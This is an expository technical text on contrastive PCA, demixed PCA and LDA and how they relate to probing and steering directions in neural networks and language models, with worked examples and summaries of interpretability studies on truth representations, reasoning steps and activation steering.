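Contrastive PCA looks for structure inside a dataset without any labels for it. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, use a second dataset, the background, that shares the uninteresting variation but lacks the pattern they are looking for. With $C_X$ as the covariance of the target data and $C_Y$ as that of the background, the first axis is the unit vector $v$ that maximises

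$$v^\top(C_X-\alpha C_Y)\,v .$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary PCA of the target. Larger values penalise directions in which the background varies.

To see the effect of $\alpha$, we can take class A alone and add a third coordinate, unrelated to the subgroups, with a variance of 50. The background is a similar population without subgroups.

| Coordinate | Target variance | Background variance | First axis when |
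|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (subgroups) | 9 | 0.59 | $\alpha$ is between 0.83 and 25.7 |
| Vertical | 0.25 | 0.25 | $\alpha$ is above 25.7 |
| Third (irrelevant) | 50 | 50 | $\alpha$ is below 0.83 |

If $\alpha$ is too small, the method selects the irrelevant coordinate, as PCA does. If it is too large, the method selects the vertical coordinate only because the background varies least along it. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) describes the same shift from maximising variation in the target to minimising variation in the background.

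Abid and colleagues applied contrastive PCA to 77 protein measurements from mice that had received shock therapy, some of which had Down syndrome. PCA didn't separate the mice with Down syndrome from the others, but contrastive PCA mostly did, using mice that hadn't received shock therapy as the background. In another test, they placed handwritten 0s and 1s on photographs of grass and used other photographs of grass as the background. PCA mixed the two digits, but contrastive PCA separated them. The background doesn't have to match exactly, since Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, got similar results with photographs of bikes or the sky.

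Another class can serve as the background. *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (2019) contrasts one cluster with the other points. On handwritten digits, the strokes that set a digit apart were clearer in its weights than in PCA's. *Contrastive multiple correspondence analysis (cMCA)* adapts the idea to categorical data to find hidden subgroups in political parties. In the running example, using B as the background for A would fail because both classes have the same covariance. With $\alpha=1$, the two matrices cancel and no direction is better than any other.

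Having to choose $\alpha$ can also lead users to see the patterns they hope for. The software of Abid and colleagues tries 40 values from 0.1 to 1,000, groups the resulting planes by the angles between them and shows one plot from each of a few groups. Picking the most striking plot raises the risk that its pattern arose by chance. The method provides no p-values, so Abid and colleagues advise checking any pattern by other means. De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) say in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* that few people have adopted the method because it needs tuning.

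Maximising a ratio avoids the problem. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, write contrastive problems as generalised eigenvalue problems, the same form as LDA. The simplest ratio is $v^\top C_Xv/v^\top C_Yv$. In the table above, it is 15.3 for the horizontal coordinate and 1 for the other two, so the subgroups come first without any $\alpha$. LDA is the special case in which the target is the whole dataset and the background is the same data with the class means subtracted. The ratio therefore shares LDA's weakness that it can favour a direction merely because a small background sample happens to vary little along it.

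### Separating several known labels

If the subgroups are already known, demixed PCA can give each label its own axes. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* developed it for brain recordings, where one neuron often responds to several things at once. Let the columns of $X$ be the data points with the overall mean subtracted. Let $X_\phi$ be the same table with the part that depends only on label $\phi$, so for a class label each point is replaced by its class mean. The method chooses matrices $D$ and $F$ to minimise

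$$\lVert X_\phi-FDX\rVert^2 .$$

$D$ contains the axes used for the plot, and $F$ contains separate axes for rebuilding the averages from the plotted coordinates. PCA uses the same axes for both steps and approximates $X$ itself. The solution comes from predicting $X_\phi$ from $X$ by ordinary least squares, then applying PCA to the predictions.

With only the two class labels of the running example, the least-squares matrix is $S_BS_T^{-1}$. The rebuilding axis is then the mean difference and the plotting axis is the discriminant axis, so demixed PCA would lose the subgroups just as LDA does. Adding a second label for left and right gives another axis, along (0.78, −0.62), on which the subgroups are 6.7 standard deviations apart. This axis's downward tilt nearly cancels the difference between the class means, which are 0.31 units apart on it, compared with 2 units on the horizontal axis.

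Demixed PCA separated sources of variance, such as the stimulus and the decision, better than PCA did on 832 neurons recorded while monkeys compared two vibrations. For each component, the researchers calculated the largest share of its variance that came from a single source. This share averaged 0.98 over 15 components for demixed PCA and 0.76 for PCA, and the two methods captured almost the same total variance.

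Demixed PCA requires discrete labels and data for every combination of them. The researchers found that they needed at least about 100 neurons. No linear axis can separate two labels whose effects lie along the same directions. When combinations have unequal numbers of points, the label averages can be correlated, so such data need a rebalanced version of the method. An unknown subtype has no label, so its variation ends up in the noise.

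### One supervised axis and one unsupervised axis

A simpler plot, which needs only class labels, has the discriminant axis on the horizontal and the first principal component of the data left after removing that direction on the vertical. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* uses a related construction, keeping one demixed axis for an animal's goals and removing that axis's direction from two axes for the animal's position.

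There are two ways to remove the discriminant axis, and they give different plots. One is to subtract each point's projection onto $w$, which makes the two plotted axes perpendicular. In the running example, the plot's vertical axis is then nearly the original horizontal coordinate, and the subgroups are 7.5 standard deviations apart along it. But the class means still differ by 1.9 units on this axis, and the two plotted coordinates have a correlation of 0.34. Koren and Carmel warn that perpendicular axes can, in general, show some of the same information.

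The other way is to predict every original entry from the discriminant coordinate by linear regression, subtract the predictions and run PCA on the residuals:

$$r_i=x_i-\frac{S_Tw}{w^\top S_Tw}\,w^\top x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is centred. The two plotted coordinates are now uncorrelated. For two classes, $S_Tw$ is a multiple of the mean difference, so the residuals of both classes also have the same mean. In the running example, the second axis becomes the falling diagonal, on which the classes coincide and the subgroups are 6.3 standard deviations apart. The plot shows four clouds at the corners of a rectangle, with the class running across and the subgroup running up. This version is easier to read, because any structure on the vertical axis can't come from the difference between the class means.

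The usual alternative is to draw the PCA and LDA plots side by side, with the same colour for each class. In the running example, this shows two lumps per class on PC1 and a clean separation on the discriminant axis, but not how the two are related. About two-thirds of the class A points that LDA misclassifies come from the left subgroup, which a reader can see on the mixed plot but not on two separate histograms. Colouring the points by subgroup in both plots, or using software that highlights selected points in both, would solve this.

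With side-by-side plots, the PCA plot has two unsupervised axes, so it can show a subgroup that lies along PC2, and distances on it are never longer than in the data. On a mixed plot, the horizontal axis is usually in within-class standard deviations and the vertical axis in the units of the data, so diagonal distances mean little. An irrelevant direction with high variance can also take up the vertical axis and hide the subgroups, and with few points per dimension the horizontal gap between classes can be spurious. The two separate plots are safer for a first look at unfamiliar data, and the mixed plot is more useful for checking how a particular subgroup relates to the class boundary. Neither can recover differences that a network removed from its activations during training.

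## What do the two projections show inside a trained network?

Training can remove almost all the differences between images of the same class from an image classifier's last layer, and PCA and LDA then produce similar plots. The middle layers of a language model keep far more variation. A PCA plot of their activations may separate statements by whether they are true, by their last word, or by neither, depending on the text and on which token's activations are plotted.

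### Classes that shrink to points

Training usually continues after a classifier gets nearly every training image right, because its loss (the error measure that training minimises) can still fall. Papyan and colleagues studied this late phase in three network designs and seven image datasets. They found four changes in the last layer, which they named neural collapse:

- The activations of each class converge on their class mean, so $S_W$ tends to zero.
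- The class means become equally far from the overall mean and from one another.
- The weights that the output layer uses for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class mean.

The table shows how this affects the two projections in the running example. The class means stay at (1,1) and (−1,−1), while both within-class standard deviations shrink by the same factor.

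| Within-class spread, relative to the original | Angle between PC1 and mean difference | Separation $d'$ on PC1 | Error on PC1 | Separation $d'$ on discriminant axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39° | 0.74 | 35.5% | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 24° | 1.8 | 17.8% | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 5° | 6.1 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1° | 12.9 | almost 0 | 41 |

The discriminant axis keeps its direction, because uniform shrinkage doesn't change the shape of $S_W$. PC1 turns towards the mean difference as $S_B$ comes to dominate $S_T$. The two axes still end up about 45 degrees apart, but each class is a tight cluster on both, so it no longer matters which one we plot.

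With many classes, a flat plot of collapsed activations has a different problem. Suppose $C$ class means all lie at distance $r$ from the overall mean, with equal angles between them. Three such means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The between-class covariance is then

$$S_B=\frac{r^2}{C-1}\,P ,$$

where $P$ is the perpendicular projection onto the $C-1$ dimensions that the means span. Every direction in that space has the same variance, so PCA has no basis for choosing two of them, and tiny irregularities decide which ones it plots. The plot holds a share of $2/(C-1)$ of the variance, which is 22% for ten classes and 0.2% for a thousand. Some classes may also coincide on it. A tetrahedron seen along one of its edges, for example, has two corners in the same place. LDA has the same difficulty if the remaining within-class spread is round. Papyan and colleagues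 avoided it in their own illustration by drawing only three randomly chosen classes out of ten, in three dimensions.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree, since it begins before the late phase of training and progresses gradually. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), whether it happens depends on network size, the loss and the training procedure.

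Tight clusters in a plot of training images are weak evidence that the network will classify new images well. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, did not collapse on test images. Papyan and colleagues had found that accuracy on new images improved while collapse progressed, but the 2022 paper describes several settings in which more collapse on the training images coincided with worse results on test images or new tasks.

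Collapse also limits what the last layer can show about structure within a class. If that layer maps two subgroups with the same label to the same point, no projection of it can separate them. Earlier layers are a better place to look for subgroups. Papyan and colleagues measured only the last layer. The first layers still carry much of the variation in the pixels, so PCA and LDA can disagree there as they do on photographs of faces.

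### True and false statements

A language model has no single set of classes to collapse onto, so the researcher chooses the labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose true and false. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models short statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and ran PCA on the activations at the full stop. They picked that position because swapping activations between a true and a false prompt had shown that the activations at the end of a statement influenced the model's true-or-false output.

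In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements separated on the first two principal components. PCA doesn't use labels, so the separation can't come from overfitting to them, but it does depend on how Marks and Tegmark built the datasets. All the statements in each dataset follow one template, and each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. With little else varying, the difference between true and false could account for a large share of $S_T$.

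When something other than truth varied more, PCA showed that instead. At the last word of the statement, one token before the full stop, the leading components sometimes captured the word, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. Marks and Tegmark limited their numerical comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", to numbers between 51 and 99. When smaller numbers were included, numerical size also dominated the leading components, because the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model represents one and ten as much further apart than fifty and sixty.

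Even a clean split between true and false statements may reflect something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark plotted statements about cities together with their negations, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the two sets separated in opposite directions, with the true statements of one set on the same side as the false statements of the other. The two directions became roughly perpendicular, then lined up in later layers. One explanation they offer is that early layers represent how closely two names are associated. Paris and France are closely associated with or without "not" in the sentence, but only the sentence without it is true. A plot without the negations can't distinguish association from truth.

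### The mean difference and its correction

Marks and Tegmark also built a probe from the mean difference $m$ between true and false statements. It scores an activation $x$, with the overall mean subtracted, as $m^\top x$. For new statements from the same dataset they used a corrected score,

$$m^\top S_W^{-1}x ,$$

which, as they point out, is LDA. For other datasets they left out the correction, because the within-class covariance of one dataset may not apply to another.

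The mean difference and the discriminant axis have different purposes. In the running example, the mean difference is (2,2), the average change from class B to class A. The discriminant axis separates the classes better but almost ignores the horizontal part of that change, which is still needed to turn a typical B point into a typical A point.

Marks and Tegmark tested this by shifting a model's activations along a direction found using another dataset while the model classified translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model classified false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones, or the reverse.

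| Model | Direction found on city statements | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Mean difference | 0.58 | 0.89 |

Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, classified the translation statements about as accurately as the mean difference did, but its direction had much less effect on the smaller model's answers. Marks and Tegmark prove that for two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds LDA's axis. This suggests that LDA's axis would also be a poor choice for changing the smaller model's answers.

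A large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark computed another mean difference, between likely and unlikely endings of ordinary text, without regard to truth. This direction classified truth poorly on several datasets, yet in LLaMA-2-13B it scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same test. This may be because true translations also tend to be likely ones, as the two properties have a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset.

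### Claims without a template

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) repeated the PCA on newer models and more varied text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, city statements began to separate at layer 8 and were almost linearly separable by layer 14. They then tried two collections without a common topic. CommonClaim contains general claims written by an earlier language model and labelled by people, and CounterFact contains facts about many people and places. In both collections, true and false claims overlapped completely on the first two components.

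The model may still hold the information despite the overlap. Long and colleagues suggest that differences in wording and sentence structure account for most of the variance in such text, so the leading components don't capture truth. Their probe results don't settle the matter, because the best average accuracies for the Llama model (77% with logistic regression and 86% with a probe that allows for negation) don't show how the probes did on CommonClaim or CounterFact separately.

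Other varied datasets offer better evidence. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested linear probes on three models, including a compressed version of the same Llama model. It reports results as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
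|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.921 |
| HaluEval (questions with supplied evidence) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

These scores are probably somewhat too high. Each dataset had only 400 items, a fifth of them for testing, and the table reports the layer that scored best on those same test items. The HaluEval score may also partly reflect style, because a language model wrote the false answers. Aiersilan could already distinguish true from false answers in HaluEval with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 from how widely the first layer spread its attention, before the model had done much processing. The TruthfulQA and FEVER scores are still far enough above chance to show that a linear readout can distinguish true from false in varied text.

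One way around the problem is to reuse axes fitted to another dataset. Marks and Tegmark fitted PCA to statements about cities and projected other datasets onto the resulting axes. PC1 also separated true from false statements in more varied collections. Long and colleagues instead fitted new axes to each varied collection, which let the collection's wording determine them. The two studies used different models and token positions, so reusing axes might not work for the plots by Long and colleagues, but it would be easy to test.

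Class separation also depends on the choice of layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided the between-class variance of true and false statements by the within-class variance at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B the ratio peaked at layer 12, about a third of the way through the network. In the older Llama-2-7B it stayed nearly flat across layers for every topic except Spanish translations.

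A low ratio of this kind is a reason for caution about PCA more than about LDA. In the running example, the ratio of the variances summed over all coordinates is only 2/9.25, or about 0.22, even though the between-class variance along the discriminant axis is four times the within-class variance.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether their probes could create a truth direction the network had not learned. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROC on held-out statements fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Good separation on this dataset therefore depends on what the network learned.

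### Eight kinds of reasoning step

LDA has only one axis for true and false because they are two classes. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, applied LDA to eight classes of reasoning step. They had three language models write out solutions to mathematical problems, kept 500 to 700 correct ones for each model and dataset, and used GPT-5 to divide the text into passages with one label each. The labels were extracting information from the problem, translating it into symbols, splitting the problem into parts, recalling a formula, making a deduction, doing algebra, doing arithmetic and stating the final answer.

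For each layer, they scaled the activations to length one, reduced them to 128 dimensions with PCA and fitted all seven LDA axes. In that space, they drew a direction for each label from the mean of all other passages to the mean of passages with that label. They scored held-out passages by their positions along these directions.

An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, but there were at most 2,400 training passages (300 per label), so applying LDA directly could have caused data piling. Running PCA first prevented this by reducing the activations to 128 dimensions. That gave about 19 passages per dimension, so LDA could produce little false separation.

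The table shows AUROC computed from the average activation of each passage, then averaged over the eight labels and the middle layers. The last column gives the average of the per-label scores that Jeong and colleagues report.

| Model | Word counts only | 8 principal components | 128 principal components | 128 components, then LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.849 | 0.908 | 0.938 | 0.966 |
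| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.854 | 0.886 | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.802 | 0.846 | 0.872 | 0.940 |

The scores without LDA are high, so LDA did not create the separation. But these scores still depend on the labels, which Jeong and colleagues used to find a mean difference for each class within the 128 PCA dimensions. A score of 0.938 therefore doesn't mean that eight clusters would be visible in an unsupervised plot of PC1 and PC2.

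How much LDA adds is less certain, because Jeong and colleagues report two sets of averages for the activation probe and don't explain the difference. The averages in their comparison with word counts are lower (0.937, 0.895 and 0.899), and on those figures LDA adds nothing for the two Qwen models. The activations outperform word counts on both sets.

Jeong and colleagues ran several controls against other explanations:

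- They shuffled the training labels 1,000 times and refitted the probe. The real labels did better for every model and every kind of step, with p-values below 0.001.
- A classifier that knew only where a passage stood in the solution reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75.
- On passages containing words typical of a different kind of step, the Qwen3-8B probe still scored 0.919.
- The Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.938 and 0.948 on two other sets of problems without retraining.
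- The same procedure applied to five kinds of passage in a *Harry Potter* novel, such as questions and assertions, averaged only 0.551 across layers. With equally few examples, the reasoning steps averaged 0.936.

They also followed common tokens such as "so", "the" and "is" through the network. Occurrences of the same token in different kinds of step were mixed together in early layers, separated in the middle layers and mixed again in the last one. Since the tokens were the same, word identity alone can't explain the separation.

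The word-count control used only the words of the passage itself, while the activations also carry information about the text before it. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a step from using information from the previous 30 tokens, its score for the correct label fell. Some of the activations' advantage may therefore come from this context, and a text classifier that was also given the preceding sentences might reduce that advantage.

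The labels are also imperfect. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages, or 76%. The training and test data for Qwen3-8B shared 14 of 608 questions, too few to explain the result.

To illustrate the classes, Jeong and colleagues drew held-out passages on a version of the mixed plot from the previous section. The horizontal axis is the direction for one label, and the vertical axis is the first principal component of the remainder. They drew this plot within the seven-dimensional LDA space, which leaves out most differences between passages with the same label, so the vertical axis mainly shows how the other seven labels differ. Looking for subtypes of deduction would require computing the vertical axis from the original activations.

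### A strong pattern that no linear probe can read

Language models store a vector for each token, called an embedding, which is the input to the first layer. In many models, the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that these waves don't imply that a model can identify a number's last digit.

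Several networks of about 300 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. One was a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and another was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM's embeddings had a stronger period-10 pattern than the transformer's. But on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and stayed at chance on the LSTM.

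The covariance matrices explain why. Group the numbers by last digit and average the embeddings of 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 993. Any wave that doesn't repeat every ten numbers cancels out in this average, so the ten class means contain only the waves that do. Fu and colleagues prove that the total power $\Phi$ of these waves, leaving out the constant part, satisfies

$$\mathrm{tr}(S_B)=\frac{\Phi}{N},$$

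where $N$ is the number of embeddings. A strong pattern thus guarantees that the class means are spread out, but the formula doesn't include $S_W$. In the LSTM, the within-class spread was very uneven and the pattern lay in directions where that spread was large. The highest value of Fisher's criterion on any axis was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

A single coordinate is enough to build such a case. Each number can be written as $10t+r$, where $r$ is its last digit, and given the coordinate $Ar+Bt$. If $B$ is zero, all numbers with the same last digit have the same coordinate, and the ten classes are easy to separate. As $B$ grows, numbers with different last digits become interleaved and a linear classifier's accuracy falls towards chance. The differences between the class means depend only on $A$, so the strength of the period-10 pattern does not change.

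Even the highest value of Fisher's criterion is tiny for the LSTM, so no linear projection separates its classes well, and the failure isn't due to PCA missing a low-variance direction. Fu and colleagues found the same waves even in the frequencies of number tokens in the training text. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn according to those frequencies, a transformer still learned the waves, but its probe scores fell to chance. A model can therefore learn the waves just from how often each number occurs, without learning anything useful about last digits.

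### Directions that predict brain activity

For some purposes, the useful information in an activation lies in a few directions that PCA ranks low. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used the activations of language models to predict brain activity in people listening to the same words. Their data were recordings from electrodes inside the brain during a podcast and a film, and brain scans taken during stories.

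LDA doesn't apply here because there are no classes, but their method also chooses axes for a purpose, in this case predicting the recordings. They predicted all the recordings $Y$ from the activations $X$ with a regression that penalises large weights, giving predictions $\hat Y=XW$. They then took the singular value decomposition of $\hat Y$ and kept its $k$ leading patterns across recording sites, the columns of $V_k$. The columns of $WV_k$ are the directions in latent space that produce those patterns. They projected the activations onto these directions, fitted a new regression and tested it on held-out data. For comparison, they ran the same regression and test using PCA of the activations.

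The supervised directions reached almost their full accuracy with 1–3% of the original number of dimensions. On the podcast data, 20 directions were enough on average, while PCA generally needed hundreds. Each direction is a weighted sum of all the entries in an activation, so this doesn't mean 97% of the entries are irrelevant.

Directions fitted to some participants also worked for a participant whose data Paris and Finn had left out, so they don't just reflect noise in individual recordings. They transferred less well across datasets, but still better than PCA's directions. A few directions were also enough for a GPT-2 model with random weights, so a small number is not in itself a sign of something learned. The small number may partly reflect the recordings, because coarse measurements of the brain might contain only a few dozen predictable patterns, however rich the activations are.

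The directions are harder to interpret. They predicted the loudness of the speech better than the same number of principal components did, even though the language models had received only a transcript. Paris and Finn conclude that the directions probably represent features of the language that tend to accompany loud speech.

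## Does the model use the axis that the plot shows?

A plot alone can't show whether the model uses an axis. It is easy to confuse three claims: that a property varies along the axis, that a probe can read the property from it, and that the model's output depends on the property through it. The period-10 waves in the LSTM's embeddings were strong, but no linear probe could read a number's last digit from them. A probe can also read a property that the network hasn't learned to use. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) recovered one input bit from a late layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

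A PCA plot is evidence that activations vary along an axis, and held-out accuracy on an LDA axis is evidence that a probe can read the property from it. To test whether the model's output depends on the axis, researchers have to intervene, either by steering (adding a vector to the activations) or by ablating a direction (removing the activations' component along it).

### Filters and patterns

An entry can have a large weight on an LDA axis even if its values don't differ between the classes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why with a two-sensor example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The first sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as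 large as the first's, although it records none of the brain signal.

Their next example uses two Gaussian classes with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and the shared covariance

$$S_W=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The class means differ only in the first entry, but the discriminant axis points along (1, 2), so the second entry gets twice the weight of the first. Within each class, the second entry tends to be low when the first is high, so adding it cancels much of the spread. This raises the separation $d'$ from 2.97 with the first entry alone to 4.63.

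Haufe and colleagues call a weight vector that extracts a score a filter. Its pattern describes how much each entry tends to change when the score rises by one. To find the pattern, regress every entry on the score $w^\top x$. Each slope is the covariance of the entry with the score, divided by the variance of the score, so the slopes together are

$$a=\frac{S_Tw}{w^\top S_Tw}.$$

When $w$ is the discriminant axis of two classes, $S_Tw$ is a multiple of the mean difference $m$, as the comparison with PC1 showed. The pattern of that axis therefore points along the mean difference. In the running example, the filter is (0.222, 8), and

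$$\begin{pmatrix}10&1\\1&1.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.222\\8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10.22\\10.22\end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter gives the vertical coordinate 36 times the weight of the horizontal one, but the pattern has equal entries for the two coordinates because the class means are 2 units apart in each. A principal component's filter and pattern, however, have the same direction, because the component satisfies $S_Tv=\lambda v$.

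Anyone who maps LDA weights back onto pixels, brain regions or activation entries should therefore map the pattern too. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does this for magnetic recordings of brain activity, because raw weights are often large for sources that only help to cancel noise. A pattern is still only a statistical association, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the activations.

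### The best probe and the best steering vector

A probe classifies better when its direction cancels unrelated variation in the activations. Steering adds the direction to the activations, so any part of it that served only to cancel variation makes an unrelated change. This may be why, in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, adding the mean difference changed LLaMA-2-13B's true-or-false answers far more than adding a logistic regression probe's direction did.

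That experiment compared two fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family between LDA's axis and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda\propto(S_W+\lambda I)^{-1}m .$$

This is the shrinkage formula used earlier to reduce overfitting. In the running example, going from one end of the family to the other lowers $d'$ from 4.06 to 1.32 and raises the cosine of the angle with the mean difference from 0.73 to 1. Activation scales differ greatly between models, so Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension.

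They used a layer slightly before the middle of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness, and 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. They fitted the directions on half of the questions and reviews and tested them on the other half.

The steering effect for truthfulness was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words.

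A stronger push usually has a larger effect, but it also disturbs the model's other behaviour more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They compared all directions at the same divergence.

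Probing worked best with $\lambda$ near $\tau$, where the AUROC on held-out texts was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with much larger values of $\lambda$. In the table, the mean difference has an effect of 1, and a range contains directions that were indistinguishable from the best one in the data.

| Concept and model | Best $\lambda$ for probing | Best $\lambda$ for steering | Steering effect at $\lambda=\tau$ | Effect of best intermediate direction | Same, with matched texts |
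|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

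For truthfulness, a direction that was good for probing was poor for steering, and no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference in the main experiment. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% larger effect than the mean difference.

The gain for sentiment depends heavily on the texts used to fit the directions. Sadeghi and Becker had fitted them to the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they fitted the directions to the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The control isn't perfect, because it also shortened the texts used for fitting. The layer matters less, since with the original texts the gain appeared at every layer where the mean difference clearly affected sentiment.

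The ratio of 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma is high mainly because the mean difference became weaker. The matched prompts lacked an instruction, which cut the effect of the mean difference to a third.

The gap between probing and steering is much more stable. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in all three models, and the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where adding the mean difference did not make true answers more likely. The gap also remained when they used matched texts, in all six combinations of model and concept. Steering by rotating activations towards a direction, instead of adding it, gave the same result in the four combinations where they could make the comparison. The 60 combinations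 share three models and two datasets, so they are far from 60 independent tests.

Most of the gap is what we would expect if the model's behaviour responded only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The effect of a direction would then be proportional to its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by the size of the largest push within the side-effect limit. At the probing end of the family, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the largest push was only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as for the mean difference. The predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 along the family, but individual predictions could be well off. For example, the predicted effect for truthfulness in LLaMA at $\lambda=\tau$ was 0.38, and the measured effect was 0.21.

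The result was less clear for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know" and measured the effect on questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Steering along the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18, so it was clearly worse only in LLaMA.

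### Moving a direction to another model

Researchers also need different formulas to transfer probes and steering vectors between models. Suppose a matrix $M$ approximately converts model A's activations into model B's. A steering vector $\delta$ is a change in the activations, so it becomes $M\delta$. A probe has to give B's activations the same scores it gave the corresponding activations in A, so researchers multiply its weights by the transpose of the matrix that converts B's activations back into A's.

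Sadeghi and Becker fitted these matrices on neutral text and used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment between all pairs of their three models. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. This percentage was lower than the corresponding probe's in 11 of 12 cases, but the two percentages measure different things. The matrices also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, so part of the loss may come from the conversion rather than from the models.

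### When the two directions nearly coincide

If the mean difference and the discriminant axis are almost parallel, the choice between them hardly matters. They are exactly parallel when the mean difference is an eigenvector of $S_W$. Otherwise, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev et al., 2026) proves that the cosine of the angle between them is at least $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest within-class variance in any direction divided by the smallest.

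In the running example, $\kappa=9/0.25=36$, so the theorem guarantees a cosine of at least 0.028, or an angle of at most 88 degrees. The actual cosine is 0.73, an angle of 43 degrees. The guarantee is very loose, since even the least favourable mean difference for this $S_W$, along (6, 1), would give a cosine of 0.32.

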